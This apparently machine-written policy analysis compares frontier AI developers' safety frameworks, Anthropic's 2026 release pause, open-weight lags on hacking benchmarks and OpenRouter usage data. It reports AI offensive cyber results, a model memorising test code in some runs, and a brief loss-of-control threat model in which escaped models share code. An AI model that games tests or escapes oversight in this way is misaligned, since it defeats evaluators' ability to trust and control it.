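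Karnofsky and the critics are largely assessing different effects. He considers what a rigid promise would do when its conditions are met, and they consider how much anyone will believe the next promise. A promise that a company will abandon under pressure protects nobody when the danger arrives, but it may still persuade rivals to hold back beforehand. The old policy provided no test of which effect is larger because, by Anthropic's account, no developer had yet paused while others pushed ahead.

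### The clauses in other companies' frameworks

Williams and colleagues reproduce the passages in which other developers refer to competitors. The wording below comes from the editions in force in October 2025, except for Anthropic's, which is from July 2026.

| Developer | Trigger | What the company may do | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk | Continue development or deployment | A comparison with competitors, its effect on the decision, the benefits, and Anthropic's efforts to encourage regulation |
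| OpenAI | Another developer has a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm it | Adjust its safeguards in that area, if overall risk does not rise meaningfully and they stay stronger than the rival's | The adjustment itself, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
| Google DeepMind | A model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Change the recommended level of security | Nothing in the clause |
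| Meta | A catastrophic scenario could occur without this particular model | Treat the model as below its "critical" threshold | Nothing in the clause |

As written, OpenAI's clause is the most restrictive of the four because it keeps a minimum standard tied to the rival's. Google DeepMind's applies mainly to security against theft, although the company also says some other measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. In the February 2025 edition, the company went further and said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September.

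Meta's clause works differently, because competitors' models affect whether a model counts as dangerous. Read literally, the clause implies that if two companies each offer a model that would enable the same attack, neither model is essential and neither reaches the threshold. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft and Amazon refer more loosely to the help a model gives beyond what existing tools provide.

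### When matching a weaker rival adds no risk

Williams and colleagues accept that companies should generally consider marginal risk, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. Matching a weaker competitor leaves total risk unchanged only under conditions that often do not hold.

For deliberate misuse, they name three conditions under which matching a rival's weaker safeguards is harmless. Wrongdoers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a well-known model if its safeguards were weaker. If 600 of them already know about a rival with weaker safeguards and can use it just as well, matching the rival gives those 600 nothing new, but the other 400 get help they would not otherwise have had. The claim that matching is harmless therefore assumes that nearly everyone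 would switch, and a company cannot find out whether users would do so by testing models. The third condition can fail even if everyone would switch, because two models with different strengths can enable more harm together than either could alone.

The number of accidents, by contrast, depends on how many people use the product. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a badly safeguarded chatbot seriously harms one user in a million. A rival whose chatbot is this badly safeguarded and has 10 million users causes 10 cases. If a company with 200 million users adopts the same standard, the total rises to 210, even though the worst chatbot on the market is no worse than before. Harms that grow in this way include bad health advice and the worsening of mental illness, according to Williams and colleagues.

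The danger of losing control of a model also grows with the number of models. If each model independently carries a 1% chance of this, the chance of losing control of at least one is almost 2% with two models and almost 10% with ten. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might exchange code or strengthen one another's harmful behaviour, which could raise the total risk further.

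To establish that the conditions hold, a company must find out whether the rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold, whether that model's safeguards are weaker, and whether relaxing the company's own safeguards would raise total risk. Developers struggle with the first question even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A rival may keep some safeguards secret, and others are hard to detect from a model's behaviour. On every question, commercial pressure favours the answer that would let the company relax its safeguards. Joint testing helps, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried it. But the frameworks Williams and colleagues examined do not explain how the companies would make these judgements.

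### Do small marginal risks add up?

If several companies have similar clauses, standards can fall suddenly, because one developer's release of a powerful model with poor safeguards gives each of the others a reason to relax its own. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than that developer's would limit the fall, but not by much if that developer has almost none. If every company adopted OpenAI's rule, they could all end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than the weakest developer's.

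Standards can also fall slowly, as the small increases in risk described earlier accumulate. The increases compound if each company measures them from the current level, so ten decisions that each raise total risk by 5% leave it 63% higher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called this "risk creep".

The objection is correct, but it applies to a moving baseline rather than to marginal reasoning in general. If the companies had agreed to stay within 5% of the starting level, the first decision would have used up the whole allowance. Anthropic already uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, which depends on whether a model can replace experts a team would have needed in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Competitors' later releases do not change that baseline, although they can still affect what Anthropic decides to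 do about a model that crosses the threshold.

The problem is harder when several causes together are more than enough to produce the harm. Williams and colleagues use the example of a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that its own precautions would have made no difference. This differs from a case where small risks add up, because each mine's separate effect is zero and the worker still dies. Some courts would nevertheless hold every operator liable, which counts against any company that excuses itself by pointing to the others.

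That reply settles who is to blame but does not give one company more influence. Exposure at two mines is enough to make the worker ill, so he stays healthy only if at least four of the five protect him. The first three to do so make no difference to his health unless a fourth follows. Similarly, when an AI capability is widely available, an early refusal has practical value mainly if it makes other developers more likely to refuse too. A clause that lets each company relax its precautions whenever one rival does makes them less likely to follow.

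### Does influence also run upward?

Anthropic said in 2024 that it wanted its policy to be an example that others could draw on. When it explained its 2026 rewrite of the policy, it judged that this had worked in part. According to thezvi, the successes included getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop their own frameworks. Anthropic's account is not impartial, because the company is claiming credit for itself.

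The timing fits the claim. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed in February 2025. GovAI's list of thirteen organisations with a framework by October 2025 also includes xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver, G42 and Shanghai AI Lab, so the practice had spread well beyond Anthropic's closest competitors.

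The cluster in February 2025 has another likely cause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris that February. A shared deadline can lead companies to publish similar documents at about the same time, even if none is copying another. But the promise may have drawn on existing frameworks, and legislation may have too. GovAI describes these policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If legislators draw on a developer's framework, the developer can influence rivals that would never have copied it voluntarily.

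Several kinds of evidence could distinguish imitation from a common cause. A framework would suggest imitation if it appeared before any deadline or legal duty, if it came from a company that no such duty covered, or if it shared unusual details with an earlier framework and no government had asked for those details. Internal records or testimony from the people who wrote the documents would be stronger evidence. If the first company later changes its mind, companies that copied it voluntarily should also be more likely to follow than companies under a legal duty.

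Anthropic broadened the exception about competitors in its safety framework in October 2024. Google DeepMind added a similar exception in February 2025 and OpenAI did so in April, though neither had one in its first framework. The companies may simply have faced the same commercial pressure. But if the order of adoption is evidence that Anthropic's caution spread to other developers, it is equally evidence that this exception spread.

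The number of frameworks is also a poor measure of how far the practice affects users. A company can publish a framework but set its thresholds so high that it never withholds a model. Showing that one developer's caution changed what users can get from other companies would require evidence that a rival delayed a model or strengthened a refusal because of the first developer's choice.

### What the texts show about conduct

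A policy is good evidence of what a company has publicly committed to do, but weaker evidence of what it will do under pressure. Comparing editions shows when the commitments changed. The events of November 2026 at Anthropic show how far a company's actions under pressure can differ from its commitments.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models. According to a document published the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The same threshold defines a "highly capable" model in the appendix on competitors, so the firmest commitments were close to applying. The duty to delay would still depend on whether Anthropic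 had clear evidence of a lead.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a proactive step and did not present it as a response to a particular danger. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will sometimes pause voluntarily than that the appendix works. It also shows that a company may pause without a binding promise to do so, even with competitors close behind.

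The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than the argument against lone pauses implies. The company had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Yet Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that the shares jumped on the news. One day's share price reflects what investors expected and is not evidence of whether customers would wait. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), which is different from delaying their own next model.

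Outside reviewers can find things that a company's policies don't mention. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the research group METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei publicly called for a slowdown while the review was under way. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, which makes the conclusion harder to check.

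Companies can change their procedures as well as their intentions, though procedures are easier to verify. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that if all seven of Anthropic's co-founders agree, they can dissolve the Long-Term Benefit Trust with the support of a majority of shareholder votes. The policy requires an annual outside review, which checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but does not judge the results.

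Non-binding goals can still have an effect. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that in October 2026 it completed a system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters, almost three months ahead of its target. The January training date is less certain. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security work had not progressed enough, but he also said that smaller-scale research was continuing and would recover some of the lost time. Users may therefore wait less than the full six weeks for the next model, or considerably longer.

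## Capability tests: how soon other suppliers offer the same

Whether a six-week delay keeps a capability from users depends on how soon other suppliers match it. Researchers estimate this lag by testing many models and comparing release dates. Most of their estimates for open-weight models fall between three and eight months, but other closed developers have sometimes caught up within weeks.

### Computing a lag

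To compute a lag, a researcher scores many models on the same scale, picks an open-weight model, and looks for the earliest closed model with an equal or higher score. The lag is the time between the two release dates.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60. The earliest closed model to score at least that high is Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.45 and came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 therefore came out 153 days, or about five months, after Gemini 3 Pro.

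Small changes to the rule change the answer. Kimi K2.6 scores almost two points below Gemini 3 Pro, so strictly speaking it had not caught up. It had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.00, but GPT-5 had by then been on sale for more than eight months. The scores are also uncertain, and Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148.44 to 159.28. At the low end its match would be GPT-5, and at the high end it would have beaten GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released less than seven weeks earlier. An average over several models is steadier than a figure for one model.

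A gap in points does not correspond to a fixed number of months. Epoch reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months and eight points. It compares the eight points with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The gap between two models can also change when Epoch re-estimates the index. GPT-5 led o3, an earlier OpenAI model, by about six points in Epoch's October 2025 table, but by less than three in the 2026 table.

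### Estimates for open-weight models

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* contains the first public estimate of that lag from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI tests models' hacking ability in two ways. One uses narrow tasks that each test a specific skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. The easiest 18 suit a technically trained person with little security experience, while the hardest 8 typically need an expert with at least ten years' experience.

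AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, combines its benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so CAISI can compare models given different tests. An extra 400 points on CAISI's scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model that solves half the tasks of some kind would solve about 91% of them with 400 more points. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. Two months earlier, CAISI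 (2026) published an evaluation of another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Epoch also has an index that measures only hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses it to place Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a very different test, in which models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled.

| Tester | Tests | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
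|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | Leading models | Various | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Leading models since January 2026 | Various | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Aggregate of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not named | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
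| AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Aggregate of benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | IKEA furniture assembly | Leading models | Various | About 7 months |
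| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Not named | 6 to 7 months |

It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking, because the differences between tests are as large as the apparent trends. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found lags of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, so its newer range of 4 to 7 months suggests that the lag has shortened. But the newer range comes from only two models, and Barry's later figure is at the top of that range. The lag on Epoch's general index rose slightly, from three months to four.

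Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the lag between closed and open-weight models is shrinking fast. They divide the history of language models into three periods and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each. In the second period, a version of DeepSeek's R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the lag halves with each period. However, they chose the periods, benchmarks and starting models themselves, and three periods are too few to predict that the next lag will be two or three months.

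### Disagreement about GLM-5.3

Testers disagree about how far GLM-5.3, the newest of these models, trails closed models. Barry puts the lag at six to seven months, but *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic that suggest a shorter one. In 410 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built 50 complete, working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3, built 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was warning about the release at the time, so it had a reason to stress the model's strength.

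The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three at least once, which Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes as Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 trails closed models by about eight months if it has only matched GPT-5.2, and by less if it has matched a later model.

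Part of the disagreement comes from treating hacking as one skill. According to Z.ai's figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a benchmark for finding flaws, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. At finding flaws, Z.ai had caught up with a model released about two months earlier. But in a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, so Z.ai had not yet caught up at that skill.

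### Why the estimates differ

The lag is longer on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks but almost seven on its ranges, where it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks.

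Scores for partial progress can also hide a gap at the most dangerous stage. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It made progress on many of the 41 exploit-building tasks, but never reached the point where an attacker can run code of their choice on the target. The best closed models reached that point on an average of 20 tasks.

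The lag also depends on which release date is used. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported the announcement of GLM-5.3 on 14 August, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai staged the release and published the weights only after two weeks of evaluation. A lag calculated from the announcement date is therefore two weeks too short for anyone who needed the weights.

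The months that a closed model spends unreleased matter more. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate that Claude Fable 5 was released 114 days after Mythos finished training, assuming that training ended in mid-February. Lags based on public release dates leave out this time, so they understate the closed developers' lead.

This omission can make restraint look less effective than it was. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and withholds it until June, and a rival releases an equivalent in August. The public release dates are two months apart, but the rival took seven months to catch up, and the developer's decision kept the capability from everyone for the first five.

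Weak elicitation, where testers fail to get the best out of a model, makes open-weight models look further behind than they are if it mainly affects them. AISI did not adapt its set-up to these models and thinks it probably underestimates them slightly. The effect can be large. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that, in tests by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when given two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when given ten million. Lyptus estimated the open-weight lag at 5.7 months, using 291 tasks.

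Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI tested this with a private benchmark that developers could not have trained on, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, but they prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it.

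Familiar test material causes a similar problem. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, it found that GLM-5.3 had drawn on memorised code in roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. Closed models do this too, so the effect on the lag is unclear. Tests that are too easy hide gaps between models. All five models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 95% on its three mathematics benchmarks.

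Unreleased models and tuning to benchmarks make the lag look too short, while weak elicitation makes it look too long. AISI describes its own elicitation error as slight, but Z.ai's coding claim was wrong by more than one model generation. The real capability lag is therefore probably somewhat longer than the published averages.

The gap in what users can get may be shorter, because CAISI switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability, while the public versions keep them. A user blocked by a filter may get more help from a weaker open-weight model, as Hugging Face did.

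### Closed rivals

Someone whom one closed developer turns away can often try another. Epoch's scores show how soon a second developer matched the leader in three recent cases:

| Leader | Follower | Time to match |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3: 147.27, 16 April 2025 | xAI's Grok 4: 147.43, 9 July 2025 | 84 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5: 150.00, 7 August 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro: 153.45, 18 November 2025 | 103 days |
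| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro: 153.45, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2: 153.72, 11 December 2025 | 23 days |

The average is ten weeks. Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 each scored less than 0.3 points above their predecessors, but the uncertainty range for each score is about ten points wide, so it is safer to say that they tied than that they took the lead.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro came out, which is almost certainly too soon to have built it in response. Both companies must have been developing similar models at the same time. If Google DeepMind had withheld Gemini 3 Pro, users would probably still have had GPT-5.2 by about the same date, unless OpenAI had felt less pressure to release it.

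A general index can miss a lead in one skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* examines the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. Both models date from April 2026. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview 65.6%, but in exploit development GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development. Anthropic was therefore closer to being a pivotal supplier for that skill than for hacking in general.

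That position soon no longer held for every kind of attack. By the time of the joint UK and US test of Kimi K3, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, two of them in at least six of ten attempts. But testers had switched off the filters, so these results do not show that the four companies' models would help a customer carry out such an attack with the filters on.

The difference between weeks and months matters if defenders use the time. If software owners halve the number of exposed systems every two months, as in the earlier illustration, 77% would still be exposed if a rival matched the leader after 23 days, 31% after 103 days, and 9% after seven months. A closed rival that matches the leader can still refuse dangerous requests, while users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. The longer lag before an open-weight match therefore applies to many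 of the requests that developers most want to block.

### What followers depend on

Followers need computing power, but apparently much less than leaders do. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about eleven times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, for GPT-5. Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. xAI appears to have used more computing power than either company, though the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 is equally speculative.

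A follower can also make large gains without a new base model, the product of the first and usually largest stage of training. In its model card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai attributes all the improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the later stage that teaches a model how to work and respond. GLM-5.3 was announced two months after GLM-5.2 and scored more than twice as high on exploit-building benchmarks. Z.ai also says that hacking ability developed faster than it expected as it expanded this training. If this is right, companies that want a better programming assistant may unintentionally produce a better hacking tool, and a leader won't prevent that by keeping its hacking research secret.

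Rivals also learn from published research and from staff who change employers. According to Cloutier and colleagues, rivals identify a leader's main advances, work out how it achieved them, and copy them. By mid-2024, every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time to work on an answer, so OpenAI's competitors knew the general approach before OpenAI demonstrated it with o1-preview that September. Cloutier and colleagues also mention an exodus from Meta's research group to Mistral, the French company whose open-weight Mixtral model helped close the gap with GPT-4. They do not estimate how many months rivals save through published research or hiring.

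In distillation, a developer sends a leading competitor's model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of building GLM-5.2 this way, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. GLM-5.2 came out less than eight weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. That might have been enough time for extra post-training, but probably not for building a model from scratch.

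Limiting access to a model makes it harder to distill, but other developers can still read research, hire staff and buy computing power. The limit also stops hindering distillation once a comparable model is on general sale. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that month and Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, both before GLM-5.3 appeared. If Z.ai distilled anything, it could have used GPT-5.5 or Fable 5.

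GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview's count of complete exploits after four months. GLM-5.2 had lagged Claude Opus 4.6, which was on general sale, by about the same time. Restricting access to Mythos Preview may have slowed Z.ai a little, but these figures don't suggest a large effect. Barry's longer estimate could reflect some slowing or his use of a different index. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to compare lags behind several restricted models with lags behind similar models on general sale.

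### The cost of running an equivalent

Followers' models are often cheaper to use than the closed models they match. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the average cost was $15.17 with Opus 4.6 compared with $6.12 with GLM-5.2, and $12.50 with Opus 4.5 compared with $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

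These comparisons favour the cheaper models because they include only tasks that both models solve reliably. Suppose GLM-5.2 solves a harder task once in five attempts, at $6.12 an attempt, and Opus 4.6 solves it every time for $15.17. Each success then costs an average of about $31 with GLM-5.2, twice as much as with Opus 4.6. The user also has to recognise which attempt worked.

Running a leading open-weight model privately takes powerful hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year. Someone who wants to use a home computer, so that no hosting company sees the requests, may therefore wait up to a year for comparable performance, which is three to four times the average lag on Epoch's general index. The finding predates the 2026 models, so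 the wait may have changed.

For some attacks, a model several months behind the leader is good enough. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working one-click attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. In one of Anthropic's tests, described by Kumari, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention. Withholding a stronger model can't remove these capabilities from users who already have the weights, but it can delay attacks that GLM-5.3 can't carry out.

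## Market data: entry, use and switching

Capability tests can show that an equivalent model exists, but not whether users switch to it after another model refuses their request. Sales and usage records provide some evidence of switching, but most public records come from marketplaces for software developers, who can switch much more easily than other people.

### Counting suppliers

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted the models listed on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one interface. The total more than doubled in 2025, from 253 in January to 651 in December, and the number of organisations that had created the models rose from 43 to 85. These totals are cumulative, so they include some models that are no longer available. They leave out the hundreds of thousands of models on Hugging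 Face that nobody offers as a ready-made service.

Nearly all the new creators publish open-weight models. By December, 75 of the 85 creators did, while the number of creators of closed models had stayed at ten since April.

Few companies are near the frontier. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked third on a general capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A user who needed a model of that standard could therefore choose among about three developers.

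Easier tasks have many more suppliers. Demirer and colleagues used an Artificial Analysis index on which the best model scored above 0.7 in December 2025. Models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. More than half of the models released in the previous six months scored above 0.4, so most new models were probably good enough for translation.

Other requirements can shorten the list further. Clark (2026) recommended four open-weight models in *The Open Weight Models that Matter*, published on OpenRouter's blog in June 2026, and only one of them, MiniMax M3, could take in images and video. For a particular task, a user may have only one or three suppliers to choose from, even on a marketplace that lists 85.

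The number of companies that run models for customers grew from 27 in late 2024 to 90 a year later. Most closed models are available from a single host, while 14 open-weight models had at least ten. If one host stops offering one of these open-weight models, users can switch to another, but every host that runs the original weights supplies the same trained refusals.

Customers may also ignore most of the suppliers available to them. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration as the sum of squared percentage market shares, so it reaches 10,000 when one seller has the whole market. For translation on OpenRouter it was nearly 8,000, about what it would be if one seller had 89% of the market and another had 11%. Translation was the most concentrated category, even though it needs the least capable models. If the leading model disappeared, its users would have plenty of adequate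 alternatives that hardly any of them had been using.

### What a new release displaces

When a new model arrives, use of its close substitutes should fall. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked for such falls in the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped immediately, but use of rival models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, gained users quickly, with no obvious drop in use of comparable models. Fradkin concludes that some releases mainly replace a developer's own older model and others expand the market.

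Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues later found the same pattern in more releases. Claude 4 Sonnet took most of its use from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a very large share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week in August 2025, while use of the other leading models continued on trend. Its price was subsidised, and one popular coding app offered it free, so some of that traffic may have been work nobody would have paid for.

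These cases suggest that if Anthropic had not released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of the people who moved to it would probably have kept using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a while. Holding back the upgrade would therefore have limited what they could do, even though rivals had models on sale. This inference applies to weeks rather than years, because the comparisons cover only short periods around each release and some users would have switched to rivals' next models. It does not apply to a refusal that a developer builds into all its models, since users could not avoid the refusal by staying on an older one.

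The method has no comparison group. If a large app happened to join OpenRouter in the week of a release, the extra traffic would look like market expansion. OpenRouter also grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion during the three months Fradkin studied. In a market growing that quickly, a model's use can rise even as it loses customers to a new rival, so these studies may miss some switching between developers.

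Users who adopt a model early may be especially unlikely to switch. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It found that some groups of early users keep using a model far longer than people who arrive later. The paper's explanation, the "Glass Slipper" effect, is that the model was the first to meet a need of these users well.

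If that is right, a developer that delays a model for safety risks losing such users to whichever rival meets their need first, and may not win them back when it releases its own model. But early adopters may just be more committed people. All these users were also free to stay, so their loyalty is weak evidence of what they would do if the model began refusing their requests.

### The price and share of open-weight models

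Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models and found that open-weight models were about 87% cheaper than closed ones, after controlling for benchmark score and several other characteristics. One cause is competition between hosts, since any company with enough computing power can run the same weights and undercut the others.

The paper's introduction says the open-weight share of tokens stayed consistently below 30% despite this discount, but its weekly figures show the share rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December as xAI's cheap closed models became popular. Aubakirova and colleagues, also using OpenRouter's data, put the share at about a third in late 2025. The two studies probably count some traffic differently, so a difference of a few points between them means little.

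Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for why users pay so much more for closed models. The benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or users may undervalue open-weight models because of their reputation, worries about privacy or poorer customer support. If the quality differences are real, a user who switches after a refusal loses something. If reputation is the obstacle, a refusal may push the user to try a model that turns out to be just as good.

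The share rose sharply in 2026. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that connects businesses' applications to many developers' models, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives monthly figures. For OpenRouter, the investor Tunguz compared models he could classify as open or closed, and Taboga calculated the share held by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

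| Source | Date | What the share covers | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | December 2025 | Open-weight models on OpenRouter | 25% |
| Vercel | April 2026 | Four open-weight developers on Vercel's gateway | 11% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | The same four | 29% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | The same four | 36% |
| Tunguz | June 2026 | Open-weight models, out of those classified, on OpenRouter | 69% |
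| Taboga | July 2026 | Everything on OpenRouter except the four US companies' closed models | 77% |

Vercel's figures are lower partly because they count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Taboga's 77% is too high as an open-weight share because it includes other companies' closed models. By mid-2026, open-weight models therefore handled at least a third of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and probably most of those on OpenRouter.

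Few of those tokens can have come from people who stopped using closed models entirely. Taboga estimates that weekly use of the four US companies' closed models on OpenRouter nearly tripled between January and July 2026, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. Their share fell from 62% to 23% because total use grew almost eightfold.

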